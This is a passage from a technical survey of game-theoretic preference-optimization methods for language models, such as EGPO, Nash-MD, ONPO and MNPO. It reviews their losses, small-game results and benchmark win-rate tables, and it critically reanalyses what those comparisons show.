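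Zhou and colleagues implement EGPO with a form of the IPO loss that uses three answers. For answers y and y′ and an opponent's answer y″, the model minimises

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)\,\mu(y')}{\pi(y')\,\mu(y)}-\frac{I(y,y'')-I(y',y'')}{\tau}\Big)^2,$$

where I(y, y″) is 1 if the judge prefers y to y″ and 0 otherwise. The opponent's answer comes from the current policy for the trial gradient step and from the trial policy for the real one. Both steps start from the same parameters, so the trainer needs to keep a copy of them. One gradient step replaces the usual inner training loop, which never runs long enough to reach its exact minimum.

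The match with the theory is exact when each answer has its own adjustable parameter and y and y′ are drawn uniformly from all possible answers. Uniform sampling from a language model would produce nonsense, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it by sampling from the current policy at a high temperature of 2, choosing each token from the ten most likely.

Tiapkin and colleagues depart further from their algorithm in their language-model version, which has no look-ahead opponent. Both answers come from the current policy, and the gradient raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. A third model, called the target, is a moving average of the policy's past parameters, and a penalty keeps the policy near it. The justification is again the proximal point step. If the target moved slowly enough, the policy would settle at the penalised best response to itself before the target caught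 up. With the averaging weight of 0.1 in their main experiment, the target lags by about ten gradient steps. Nash-EMA uses its moving average as the opponent, whereas Tiapkin and colleagues use theirs as a second anchor.

If every answer's log-probability is within ε of the exact value, apart from a shared constant, their theory for inexact half-steps guarantees that no rival in the regularised game beats the policy by more than 4√ε/τ. This condition is demanding, since a margin of 0.05 at τ = 0.008 would require ε to be about 10⁻⁸.

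ONPO is the easiest to implement. The current policy writes pairs of answers, the judge picks the winners, and the model trains twice on the same pairs with a squared loss like INPO's. The first pass produces the next auxiliary policy. The second starts from that policy and produces the one that will write the next answers. ONPO needs the same amount of judging as INPO but about twice as much training. The algorithm returns the last policy, although the theorem covers only the average.

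### Results on small games

Zhou and colleagues first ran the methods on games small enough for exact updates. EGPO's duality gap fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the theorem predicts. Its lead was largest at the weakest penalty, τ = 0.01, and plain penalised self-play did about as well at stronger penalties. The pattern is similar in the Sunday game. At τ = 0.1 and η = 5, near the equilibrium, one extragradient step leaves 36% of the remaining distance to it, while two plain steps, which need the same amount of judging, leave 48%. At τ = 0.008 and the same η, extragradient converges and plain self-play does not.

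Nash-MD, with a constant reference share of 0.125, quickly levelled off at a larger gap. The policy-gradient version, Nash-MD-PG, converged only under strong penalties.

Tiapkin and colleagues tested neural networks on games with preferences that depend on a random context and that a Bradley–Terry model cannot fit. Their method did no better than online IPO after 500 steps, but it beat every baseline from about 1,000 steps, and its lead grew over runs of up to 50,000 steps, averaged over ten seeds. EGPO was less stable in these tests than in its own paper. Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that two half-steps are not enough to stabilize a neural network. Like Zhou and colleagues, though, they ran the competing methods themselves. The best version of their method also used a shrinking weight in its moving average, so the target changed more and more slowly, whereas the language-model version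 kept the weight constant.

Wang and colleagues use Kuhn poker to illustrate the problem MPO is meant to solve. Even in this tiny card game, the final policies from standard deep reinforcement learning methods were far from equilibrium.

### Results on language models

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, for ten epochs on prompts from a safety dataset. Another copy of Gemma-2-2B, trained on human preferences, served as the judge. The table gives ranges over the two best checkpoints of each method.

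| Method | Win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9–77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD with the IPO-style loss | 72.8–72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Penalised self-play with the IPO-style loss | 71.8–72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| MPO | 70.2–71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Nash-MD-PG from TRL | 55.1–55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

EGPO has the best results, but its lead over MPO is small. The two versions of Nash-MD differ by about 18 points against the reference, far more than EGPO differs from either MPO or self-play. Both versions use nearly the same opponent, so most of that gap must come from the loss, the trainer or its settings. The same judge supplied the training signal, picked the checkpoints and decided the final comparisons, which could favour a method that exploits the judge's errors.

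MPO beat the reference less often than Nash-MD did, yet it beat Nash-MD head to head. Zhou and colleagues read this as evidence of non-transitive preferences. But both models beat the reference, so there is no cycle, and a judge that assigns each answer a single score could produce the same pattern if one model's answers varied more in quality than the other's.

Tiapkin and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a judge of the same size.

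| Method | Win rate against the SFT model | Mirror prox's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash mirror prox | 87.2% | – |
| Penalised self-play | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| Online IPO | 84.5% | 52.9% |
| Online DPO | 83.8% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD | 80.3% | 64.0% |

The reported uncertainty is about one percentage point. Penalised self-play is Nash mirror prox without the moving-average target, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of a second anchor. The comparison does not test a look-ahead opponent, because neither method has one. Nash-MD came last among the trained models here too. These runs used TRL. Zhou and colleagues also got a weak version of Nash-MD with TRL but a better result with their own trainer, which suggests that the method may deserve a higher place.

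The ONPO experiments used larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and outside benchmarks. A pairwise preference model judged answers during training, and GPT-4 compared the finished models' answers with those of a baseline model.

| Method | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated DPO | 32.0 | 22.2 | 28.3 | 31.9 |
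| SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 48.6 | 36.4 |

AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length, and Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult user questions. ONPO beat INPO on AlpacaEval by 7.5 points with Mistral and 4.4 with Llama. On Arena-Hard, it was 4.4 points ahead with Mistral and 0.6 behind with Llama. The Llama margins are hard to trust because they are smaller than the difference between two papers' AlpacaEval scores for the same baseline, SPPO. The INPO paper, from largely the same team, reported 32.8, nearly six points away from the ONPO paper's score, with what appears to be the same starting model and judge.

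The gain may come from larger steps rather than from the forecast. After the first round, the ONPO update amounts to a plain self-play step of twice the size, since it applies the same scores twice, and after three rounds it has moved four steps' worth. A fair control would be INPO with a larger step. In the ENPO experiments, doubling INPO's step size lowered its score slightly, which counts against this explanation, though those runs started from a different model. ONPO itself stayed ahead of the best Mistral baseline at every step size tested between about 67 and 200, all far above the theorem's limit of one half.

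## Training against a population

A single opponent exposes only the weaknesses that its answers exploit. In the Sunday game, training against the reference led to a policy that always recommends television and loses to a recommendation to read. A group of opponents that included one that often recommended reading would have exposed this weakness.

Judges also differ. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), the average verdict of several preference models differed from the reference judge's on 19.4% of labelled comparisons. A policy that wins under one judge may therefore lose under another, and some methods give each player its own judge.

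### Double oracle and leagues

Double oracle is a systematic method from game theory for building a population of opponents. It starts with one policy and adds the best response to it. It then finds the equilibrium of the game in which players may choose only among the policies collected so far, adds the best response to that equilibrium, and repeats. It stops when no response wins more than half the time against the equilibrium. In the Sunday game this takes two additions.

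| Population | Equilibrium of the smaller game | Answers it gives (A, B, C) | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | μ | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | C | 0.06 |
| μ, always C | always C | (0, 0, 1) | B | 0.20 |
| μ, always C, always B | 56% μ, 28% C, 17% B | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | none | 0 |

The last three policies also form a cycle: μ beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats μ 56%. Their equilibrium is an even mixture of the Sunday game's three answers. Fictitious play needed about 90 policies to bring exploitability below 0.01. But this game has only three answers, and *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) notes that in the worst case double oracle must add every pure strategy, though it often stops early. The result is also a mixture of three models, each exploitable alone.

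*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presents policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that extends double oracle to games too large for exact best responses. PSRO uses reinforcement learning to train each new policy against a weighted mixture of the population. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. The drawback of training only against equilibrium mixtures is that the policy never trains against opponents that no equilibrium would include. PSRO also takes a lot of compute because each new policy needs its own reinforcement learning run. That run may still not find a good response, according to *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022).

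League training adds specialized roles. A main agent trains to beat all the other agents, a main exploiter trains to find weaknesses in the main agent, and league exploiters train to find weaknesses in the whole population. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a league for a fighting game with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. The league trained for about 700 million steps, compared with about 250 million for PSRO.

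No published work appears to have trained a language model on preference judgments with PSRO or a league. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each PSRO best response as a program that plays a game. Only the programs improve, and no judge compares answers. The closest thing to an exploiter in preference training is the second model in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, which adapts to the policy while the policy learns to give answers on which several preference models agree. Although its training objective did not reward winning, that policy beat one trained with the method of Munos and colleagues in 54.9% of comparisons on 500 prompts, a lead of at least two standard errors.

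### Pools of other language models

A population can also consist of existing models that never change, which takes less compute. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and the newer Qwen3-8B. The opponents wrote their answers in advance. For each prompt, the trainer picked an opponent with probability proportional to exp(−|R − R′|/T), where R and R′ are the Elo ratings of the policy and the opponent, and T controls how strongly the choice favors opponents with similar ratings. A judge model then compared each of the policy's answers with the opponent's stored answer, giving a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

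The initial ratings were 1350 for the policy and 1400, 1700 and 2000 for the opponents. With T = 200, one of the tested settings, the 14B model would initially be chosen as the opponent 79% of the time and Qwen3-8B 4% of the time. As the policy's rating rises, the stronger opponents are chosen more often.

The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 after different numbers of training steps. The untrained policy scored 33.59.

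| Opponent | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.18 | 37.52 | 35.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.11 | 34.98 | 35.84 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.18 | 34.46 | 35.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.90 | 32.63 | 34.26 |
| Pool of the last three | 36.07 | 35.02 | 38.03 |
| None (reward model) | 34.95 | 33.23 | 37.41 |

Training against the pool gave the best final score, but only by 0.6 points over training with a reward model and no opponent. At 100 and 300 steps, a much weaker opponent with 1.5 billion parameters gave better results than the pool. Without the length correction, the model trained against this weaker opponent scored 8 to 14 points below the model trained against the pool. The scores also vary by two or three points between checkpoints of the same run, and Zhao and colleagues give no error bars, so the ranking of opponents is uncertain.

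Unlike double oracle, the pool has no member trained to exploit the policy's weaknesses. If the policy and two opponents formed a cycle, the Elo ratings would also fail to identify the opponent that beats the policy.

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains the whole population together, in pools of four to nine models. In each duel, two models answer the same instruction and the others score both answers from 1 to 10. Each judge's scores are weighted in proportion to its reputation, a rating that depends on its own past duels. Early in training the method favours unequal pairs, which produce clear winners, and later it favours closely matched ones. Another algorithm learns which instructions produce informative duels and selects them more often.

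Every model then trains on the winning and losing answers from all the duels, including those it took no part in. The other models serve mainly as sources of better answers, much like the teacher in DNO. Hahn and colleagues report average scores across 12 benchmarks up to 7.4% higher than those of the strongest competing training method. They trace the gain to the choice of instructions and also found that matching opponents by reputation helped.

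### The MNPO game

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* gives its method, MNPO, a game with n players. Each writes one answer, and a judge decides whether player i's answer beats all the others at once. The player's payoff is the probability of winning minus τ KL(π_i, μ). To define the winning probability, MNPO's developers use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers:

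$$P(y_i\succ\{y_j\}_{j\ne i})=\frac{e^{R(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{R(y_j)}}.$$

Here R is a score for each answer. The developers motivate MNPO partly by pointing to preferences that form cycles, but a single score per answer rules cycles out. With this formula, the answer with the highest score is the best response to any set of opponents.

Several opponents could still help with saturation. In the earlier example, answers with scores 4 and 5 had win rates only 1.1 points apart against an opponent whose answer scored 0. Against three such opponents at once, they win 94.8% and 98.0% of the time, a gap of 3.2 points.

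The update in the theory, however, replaces the contest against everyone with an average of pairwise win rates:

$$\pi_i^{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\Big(\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j^{t}(y)\Big)^{\frac1{n-1}}\exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}P(y\succ\pi_j^{t})\Big).$$

In each update, a player starts from the geometric mean of the other players' policies and moves towards answers that beat them on average. The convergence guarantee covers players that share one judge and applies to the average policy. If all players start from the same model and follow this rule, they stay identical. The geometric mean is then the current policy, and the average win rate is the win rate against that policy, so the update is plain self-play for any number of players.

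In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) consider games in which each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others. The equilibrium policy of the two-player game is then also a symmetric equilibrium of the n-player game, so they conclude that the larger game has no theoretical advantage. Using different models as opponents could change this result, but it would also break the symmetry on which the guarantee depends.

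### Past policies as anchors

The version that MNPO's developers call time-dependent, TD-MNPO, uses past versions of the policy as the other players. With a squared distance, its loss is the average of

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)}-\sum_{j=0}^{n-2}\lambda_j\log\frac{\pi_{t-j}(y^+)}{\pi_{t-j}(y^-)}-g\Big)^2,$$

where λ_j is the weight of the policy from j rounds ago and g is a target gap between the winner y⁺ and the loser y⁻. In the algorithm, the current policy writes both answers and the judge compares them with each other. The past policies never write an answer for the policy to beat. They contribute only their probabilities for the current policy's answers, which makes them anchors.

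The exact minimum of the loss confirms this reading. For a constant g it is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\prod_{j}\pi_{t-j}(y)^{\lambda_j}\,\exp\big(2g\,P(y\succ\pi_t)\big).$$

Only the current policy appears in the win rate, as in self-play, so the loss matches the multi-player update only when every other player is a copy of the current policy.

Anchoring to older versions still dampens the circling in the Sunday game. Near the even mixture, plain self-play with η = 5 moves the policy about 15% farther from the mixture at every step. Equal weights on the two latest policies, with the same step size (g = 2.5), reduce this to about 3%. The policy still spirals outwards, whereas a strong enough pull towards the fixed reference makes it settle.

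The MNPO paper also describes a version that uses other language models in place of past ones, and compares it to knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to imitate one or more teachers. The comparison fits because training pulls a policy towards its anchors.

INPO fits the same template, with the current policy and the reference as its two anchors, and the developers list it as a three-player method. The main TD-MNPO run also has three players. Read literally, the formula gives the first round only one anchor, the starting model, because no other version exists yet. In the second round, the anchors are the current policy and the starting model, as in INPO. The anchors differ only in the third and last round, when TD-MNPO uses the model from the first round and INPO uses the reference. The two methods can also differ in their weights and target gaps.

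### What the MNPO experiments measured

The experiments started from Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter chat model from Google, and ran for three rounds. The first round used stored answers for training, and later rounds used new answers from the current policy. ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each answer separately, chose the winners, so the training preferences contained no cycles. GPT-5-mini judged the finished models. AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

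| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| TD-MNPO | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |

TD-MNPO leads on all three tests. Its largest margin over INPO, 4.2 points on Arena-Hard, is worth about 21 of the test's 500 questions. The developers tuned TD-MNPO over five values of the step-size setting and six values for the weights of past policies but ran INPO with its published settings, so some of the lead may come from tuning.

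A separate table gives means and standard deviations over three runs on AlpacaEval with three different judges.

| Judge | INPO | MNPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 49.30 ± 0.95 | 54.05 ± 1.58 | 4.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.78 ± 0.14 | 49.21 ± 0.14 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 56.16 ± 0.06 | 57.20 ± 0.09 | 1.04 |

The developers don't state whether they repeated the training or only the evaluation. They probably repeated only the evaluation, because the starting model, which they did not train, has a spread of 0.18 under GPT-5-mini, larger than that of either method. In the DENPO experiments, three training runs with the same settings typically differed by one or two points, as much as MNPO's lead under the two newer judges. MNPO does lead under all three judges, and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model it scored 42.94 against INPO's 41.48.

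AlpacaEval scores were 53.32 with one player, 54.34 with two, 57.27 with three and 57.42 with four. The one-player method has no anchor, so these runs test how many anchors help. INPO, at 56.09, already achieves more than half of the gain from two players to three. A fourth player could add little, because a three-round run has enough past policies for one only in the last round.

TD-MNPO's gains over INPO on knowledge and reasoning tests depend on a few questions. On seven tests of instruction-following, knowledge and common sense, TD-MNPO averaged 71.08 and INPO averaged 70.25. Nearly all of that difference comes from GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, where TD-MNPO answered 11 more correctly. On four mathematics and coding tests, TD-MNPO averaged 48.10 and INPO averaged 47.10. TD-MNPO solved one of the thirty problems on AIME-24, a mathematics competition, and INPO solved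 none, which accounts for 0.83 points of the one-point difference.

### A different judge for each player

In the heterogeneous version, HT-MNPO, each player has its own policy and reward model. The policy writes both answers, the reward model picks the winner, and the other players' policies serve as anchors. Because the reward models differ, the payoffs no longer add up to a constant, and the developers acknowledge that the convergence guarantee then fails.

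Suppose there are three players, each gives the other two a weight of one half, and each target gap is the difference between the two answers' rewards under the player's own judge. If the update is exact, a player's new probability for an answer is proportional to the geometric mean of the other two players' probabilities for it, multiplied by the exponential of its reward under the player's own judge. Each round therefore adds the answer's three rewards to the sum of its log-probabilities across the players, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer. Over many rounds, all three players converge on the answer with the highest total reward.

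If one judge scores A four points above B and the other two each score B one point above A, all three players end up giving A, although two of the three judges prefer B. A single reward model that summed the three scores would lead to the same answer. An extra anchor on the reference would limit the drift, and three rounds may be too few for it to matter.

| Player's reward model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
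|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 57.63 | 50.93 | 7.52 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 56.01 | 50.34 | 7.40 |
| Athene-RM | 59.64 | 51.17 | 7.07 |

The ArmoRM player, which was trained with the same judge as TD-MNPO, scored 0.4 points higher than TD-MNPO on AlpacaEval, 1.3 lower on Arena-Hard and 0.5 higher on MT-Bench. Two-player versions scored 1.8 to 3.9 points lower on AlpacaEval than the three-player version. HT-MNPO produces three models, and the one with the best AlpacaEval score has the lowest MT-Bench score, so the developer still has to choose between them.

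### When users see several answers

Cai and Zheng use a multi-player game for a different purpose. In their setting, the model writes k answers and the user picks a favourite. They want the user to prefer that favourite to a single answer from any rival model as often as possible.

The equilibrium of the ordinary two-player game can do badly here. If 51% of users prefer A to B, the equilibrium policy always answers A. Sampling ten answers instead of one doesn't help, because all ten are A, and the other 49% of users still prefer a rival that answers B.

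In Cai and Zheng's game, k + 1 players each write one answer, and a player's payoff is the probability that a random user strictly prefers its answer to all k others. The game always has a symmetric equilibrium, in which every player uses the same policy π\*. The k + 1 answers are then independent draws from one policy, so each is the user's strict favourite with probability at most 1/(k + 1). Since no player can gain by switching policies at an equilibrium, an answer from any other policy also beats all k answers from π\* at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. The k answers therefore win at least k/(k + 1) of the time, counting ties as wins. This guarantees 67% for two answers, 80% for four and 90% for nine. Cai and Zheng prove that no method can guarantee more in general, even one that trains a model to write all k answers together.

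Their analysis gives an exact solution when a fraction k/(k + 1) of users prefer A and the rest prefer B. For k = 4, 80% of users prefer A, and the equilibrium policy answers A with probability 0.59 and B with probability 0.41. Four answers from this policy include both options 85% of the time. Counting ties as wins, they win about 98% of comparisons against a rival that always answers A or one that always answers B. Four answers from the two-player equilibrium are all A, and they win only 80% of comparisons against a rival that always answers B.

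This variety lowers the win rate when the user sees only one answer. With identical answers counted as a draw, a single answer from the same policy wins only 38% of comparisons with a model that always answers A. A policy that meets the guarantee for k answers guarantees a win rate of only ℓ/(k + 1) when the user sees ℓ of them and ℓ is smaller than k, which is 20% for one answer from a policy built for four. A developer therefore has to know how many answers users will see.

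The two-player equilibrium is more useful when preferences form a cycle than when there is a clear majority. In the example from Munos and colleagues, three raters' rankings form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives each answer with equal probability. It therefore already produces variety, and at least one of two answers drawn from it wins or ties in 81% of comparisons with any fixed answer. Cai and Zheng's game matters most when a majority favours one answer and a large minority disagrees, and it requires a judge that represents those differences. If each answer has a single score that applies to every user, as in MNPO's Plackett–Luce formula, the equilibrium for any k is to give only the highest-scoring answer.

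Finding the equilibrium is harder with more than two players. Cai and Zheng prove that if a simple gradient method settles on a policy, that policy is a symmetric equilibrium, but the method may never settle. Self-play with a no-regret algorithm guarantees a win rate for all the versions from the run taken together. To use this guarantee, the developer keeps the old versions, picks one at random for each prompt, and takes all k answers from it. Coming within ε of the guaranteed win rate takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε².

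They also found a two-player form of the problem, in which the model writes k answers and the rival draws ℓ answers from its own policy. The best guarantee is k/(k + ℓ), and setting ℓ = 1 gives back the original problem. When both sides use the same policy, their gradients are opposites, so one model can play both sides even though they write different numbers of answers. If each update is exact, COMAL's staged updates then make the last model converge. Each gradient estimate needs k + ℓ answers per prompt, which Cai and Zheng consider manageable for moderate k. They have not tested the method on language models. Their guarantee also assumes that the user, or a model acting for the user, reliably picks the best of the k answers.

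## Experiments that compare opponents, and what a win rate hides

Few experiments change the opponent and hold everything else fixed. The fullest is an early summarisation study in which Munos and colleagues varied the reference policy's share of the opponent from 0 to 1. Later studies used larger models and more careful tuning, and their results agree only in part.

### The summarisation sweep

The policy was a T5 language model with 770 million parameters, first fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts. Every run lasted 10,000 steps and used τ = 0.008 and the 3-billion-parameter training judge. Munos and colleagues tried nine values of β, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, and three averaging weights for Nash-EMA. They also trained an RLHF baseline on a reward model, choosing its penalty strength from five values.

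PaLM 2 Large then compared fourteen models in a round robin, with 2,000 comparisons per pair and a sampling error of at most 2.3 percentage points. The round robin left out β = 0.875 and the slowest Nash-EMA average. It included both the final policy from each remaining Nash-EMA run and the moving average that had served as that policy's opponent. The last column below shows the highest win rate any other model in the round robin reached against the model in that row.

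| Model | Wins against SFT | Wins against self-play | Wins against RLHF | Strongest rival's wins against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3% | – | 48.9% | 59.2% |
| β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% | 59.8% | 47.0% |
| β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 50.4% | 51.9% | 57.5% |
| β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 53.0% |
| β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| β = 0.625 | 98.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% | 63.8% |
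| β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% | 28.4% | 76.2% |
| Fixed reference (β = 1) | 94.3% | 21.1% | 14.8% | 85.2% |
| Nash-EMA 0.999, final | 97.0% | 44.5% | 46.8% | 60.9% |
| Nash-EMA 0.999, average | 97.7% | 46.4% | 47.7% | 60.0% |
| Nash-EMA 0.9995, final | 96.1% | 36.2% | 32.0% | 73.0% |
| Nash-EMA 0.9995, average | 98.0% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 55.3% |
| RLHF | 99.0% | 51.1% | – | 59.8% |

The SFT model is too weak to separate the better policies. Self-play beats it 98.3% of the time and β = 0.125 beats it 98.2% of the time, yet β = 0.125 wins 59.2% of their direct comparisons. If a single score per model explained all the results, as in a Bradley–Terry model, the odds in a direct match would equal the ratio of the two models' odds against the SFT model. Self-play's 98.3% is odds of 58 to 1, so a model that beats self-play 59.2% of the time should have odds of 84 to 1 against the SFT model, or 98.8%.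 That is a lead of only half a point, about ten comparisons in 2,000. Detecting the lead at two standard errors would take about 4,200 comparisons per model against the SFT model, but only about 120 direct comparisons.

Munos and colleagues conclude that reference shares (β) from 0.125 to 0.375 consistently beat both self-play and the fixed reference. The evidence is strong for 0.125 but weak for 0.25, which won 50.4% against self-play, well within sampling error of 50%. Although β changes the policy that training aims for, nearby values should give similar results, so the win rates of 59.2%, 50.4% and 54.5% for β = 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375 probably reflect a good deal of run-to-run variation. The comparison includes one run per setting. The model with β = 0.125 beat all thirteen others, but those wins are not independent, because one lucky run would produce them all.

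The Nash-EMA results are better than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, all these models lose to RLHF and to the mixtures with β up to 0.5. But the averaged model with weight 0.9995 beat RLHF 51.0% of the time and the β = 0.5 mixture 50.3% of the time, which are effectively ties. Its strongest rival beat it 55.3% of the time, less often than self-play's strongest rival beat self-play. It also beat the final policy of its own run 65.9% of the time, although the averaged and final models from the 0.999 run were about level. A moving average is a single set of parameters, so a developer can ship it as easily as the final policy.

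These results can be explained without cyclic preferences. In the round robin, the 0.9995 average beats RLHF, RLHF beats self-play, and self-play beats the average. The margins in this cycle are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points, all smaller than the sampling error. The lead of β = 0.125 may come from steadier training rather than from an escape from circling.

### Whether the best-response model overfitted

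Munos and colleagues suggest that the β = 1 model did so badly because of "preference hacking", meaning that it adapted too closely to the training judge and to the particular SFT policy it faced. If so, it should beat the SFT policy by a very wide margin, at least under the training judge, but do badly against other opponents.

It beat the SFT policy less often than any other trained model did. Its regularised preference score against the SFT policy was 93.3% under the training judge and 94.3% under PaLM 2, compared with 98.1% and 98.3% for self-play. Its losses to other models are about what its results against the SFT policy predict. Its odds against the SFT policy are 16.5 to 1 and RLHF's are 99 to 1, so RLHF should win 86% of their direct comparisons, and it won 85.2%. General weakness would explain these results as well as a specific blind spot would.

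Poor optimisation is the more likely cause. The β = 1 run maximises the regularised preference against the SFT policy, but self-play scored higher on that measure without training for it, so the β = 1 run must have stopped short of its optimum. Saturation would slow it, and so would the fixed ½ that the update subtracts from each win probability. In self-play the average win probability is one half, so the subtraction brings the average score to zero. Once the policy wins 93% of its comparisons, an average of about 0.43 remains. Nearly every sampled summary then gets a large push upwards, and only the small differences between these pushes are useful signal. Every preference-based method also used the same learning rate and number of steps.

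The published figures allow another explanation, because they can't include the full KL penalty. The best 4% of the reference's answers win half their comparisons with each other on average, so a policy that gives only those answers can win at most 98% of comparisons with the reference. Its KL divergence from the reference is log 25, or 3.2 nats, so at τ = 0.008 its penalty is 0.026. Even with the best trade-off between win rate and penalty, no policy can score above about 0.96 in the regularised game, whatever the judge prefers. Twelve of the thirteen trained models have printed scores above that, most by more than sampling error.

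If the reported win rates leave out the penalty, 93.3% may have been the right place for the β = 1 run to stop. The missing 4.8 points would not offset the penalty if gaining them required more than six further nats of divergence. Munos and colleagues do not report the divergences, so we cannot tell from their data whether the run fell short because of poor optimisation or because the penalty took effect early. Overfitting to the SFT policy is not consistent with either explanation.

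### The same task with tuned methods

Calandriello and colleagues kept the task, the policy size and the judge size but tuned each method. They took prompts from XSum, a collection of news articles, trained for 30,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 2,000. They tried five penalty strengths for every method, and reference shares of 0.125 and 0.25 for the two methods that use a mixture. They compared each checkpoint with an RL baseline on 2,000 prompts, then used the best settings for three new runs of each method with different random seeds. Finally, they compared every new run of each method with every new run of the others on 2,000 prompts from a different part of the data.

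Each entry below is the row method's win rate, with the standard deviation across the nine seed pairings in brackets. All methods train on fresh answers. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the same kind of answer pairs as DPO but a different loss.

| Method | IPO-MD | DPO | Nash-MD-PG | SLiC | RL baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 51.5 (2.4) | 60.8 (3.8) | 62.1 (3.0) | 60.8 (2.5) | 79.1 (1.2) |
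| IPO-MD | – | 60.0 (2.8) | 60.8 (2.6) | 59.4 (2.0) | 77.8 (0.4) |
| DPO | – | – | 52.0 (4.1) | 49.3 (4.0) | 72.7 (2.0) |
| Nash-MD-PG | – | – | – | 47.9 (2.9) | 72.9 (2.0) |
| SLiC | – | – | – | – | 72.8 (1.0) |

Online IPO and IPO-MD performed equally well, so the mixture brought no gain with this loss and careful tuning. The choice of loss mattered far more, since IPO-MD's lead over Nash-MD-PG, which also uses a mixture, is larger than the lead of β = 0.125 over self-play in the earlier study.

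The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Calandriello and colleagues did not run Nash-MD-PG with β = 0. In a side experiment, they varied the reference's share in IPO-MD at a learning rate below the best one. They compared results after 12,000, 16,000 and 20,000 steps and report that mixing helped most of the time. Mixing may make up for settings that are somewhat off by slowing changes in the opponent, so that the policy overshoots less. This may reconcile the two studies, since the earlier one gave all its methods the same settings and would show that benefit.

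The size of the gains also varied with tuning and task. Nash-MD-PG with β = 0.125 beat its RL baseline 59.8% of the time in the first study and 72.9% in the second. The studies differ in tuning, prompts and number of steps, so the 13-point difference can't be attributed to any one of these. It is still larger than any advantage the mixture has shown over self-play.

### Larger models

Zhou and colleagues also compared two opponents, a mixture and the current policy, using the same kind of loss for both. The two resulting policies performed nearly equally against the reference, and the one trained against the mixture narrowly won head to head.

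| Experiment | Mixture opponent's win rate against self-play |
|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues, β = 0.125 | 59.2% |
| Munos and colleagues, β = 0.25 | 50.4% |
| Munos and colleagues, β = 0.375 | 54.5% |
| Calandriello and colleagues, β = 0.125 | 48.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 51.9–53.6% |

Apart from one run, these figures are consistent with a gain of a few points at most. The three studies use different judges and losses, so an average of the rows would mean little.

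At an even larger scale, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Gemma 3 models with 4 billion parameters. A 2-billion-parameter judge supplied the training signal, and a separate 27-billion-parameter judge compared the finished models. Their method, Nash Prox, adds a slowly moving second anchor to online IPO. Each table entry is the row method's win rate.

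| Method | Against SFT | Against online DPO | Against online IPO | Against Nash Prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 93.3% | – | 52.8% | 46.6% |
| Online IPO | 93.6% | 47.2% | – | 43.7% |
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 53.4% | 56.3% | – |

All three methods draw both answers from the current policy, so this experiment measures how much results can vary with the same choice of opponent. The methods' win rates against the SFT model are within about a point of each other, but Nash Prox beats online IPO 56.3% to 43.7% in direct comparisons. Online IPO does slightly better than online DPO against the SFT model but loses to it head to head. On the summarisation task, online IPO had beaten online DPO by a wide margin. The order was also different in the team's own runs with a 2-billion-parameter model, where the team's method beat online DPO more easily than online IPO.

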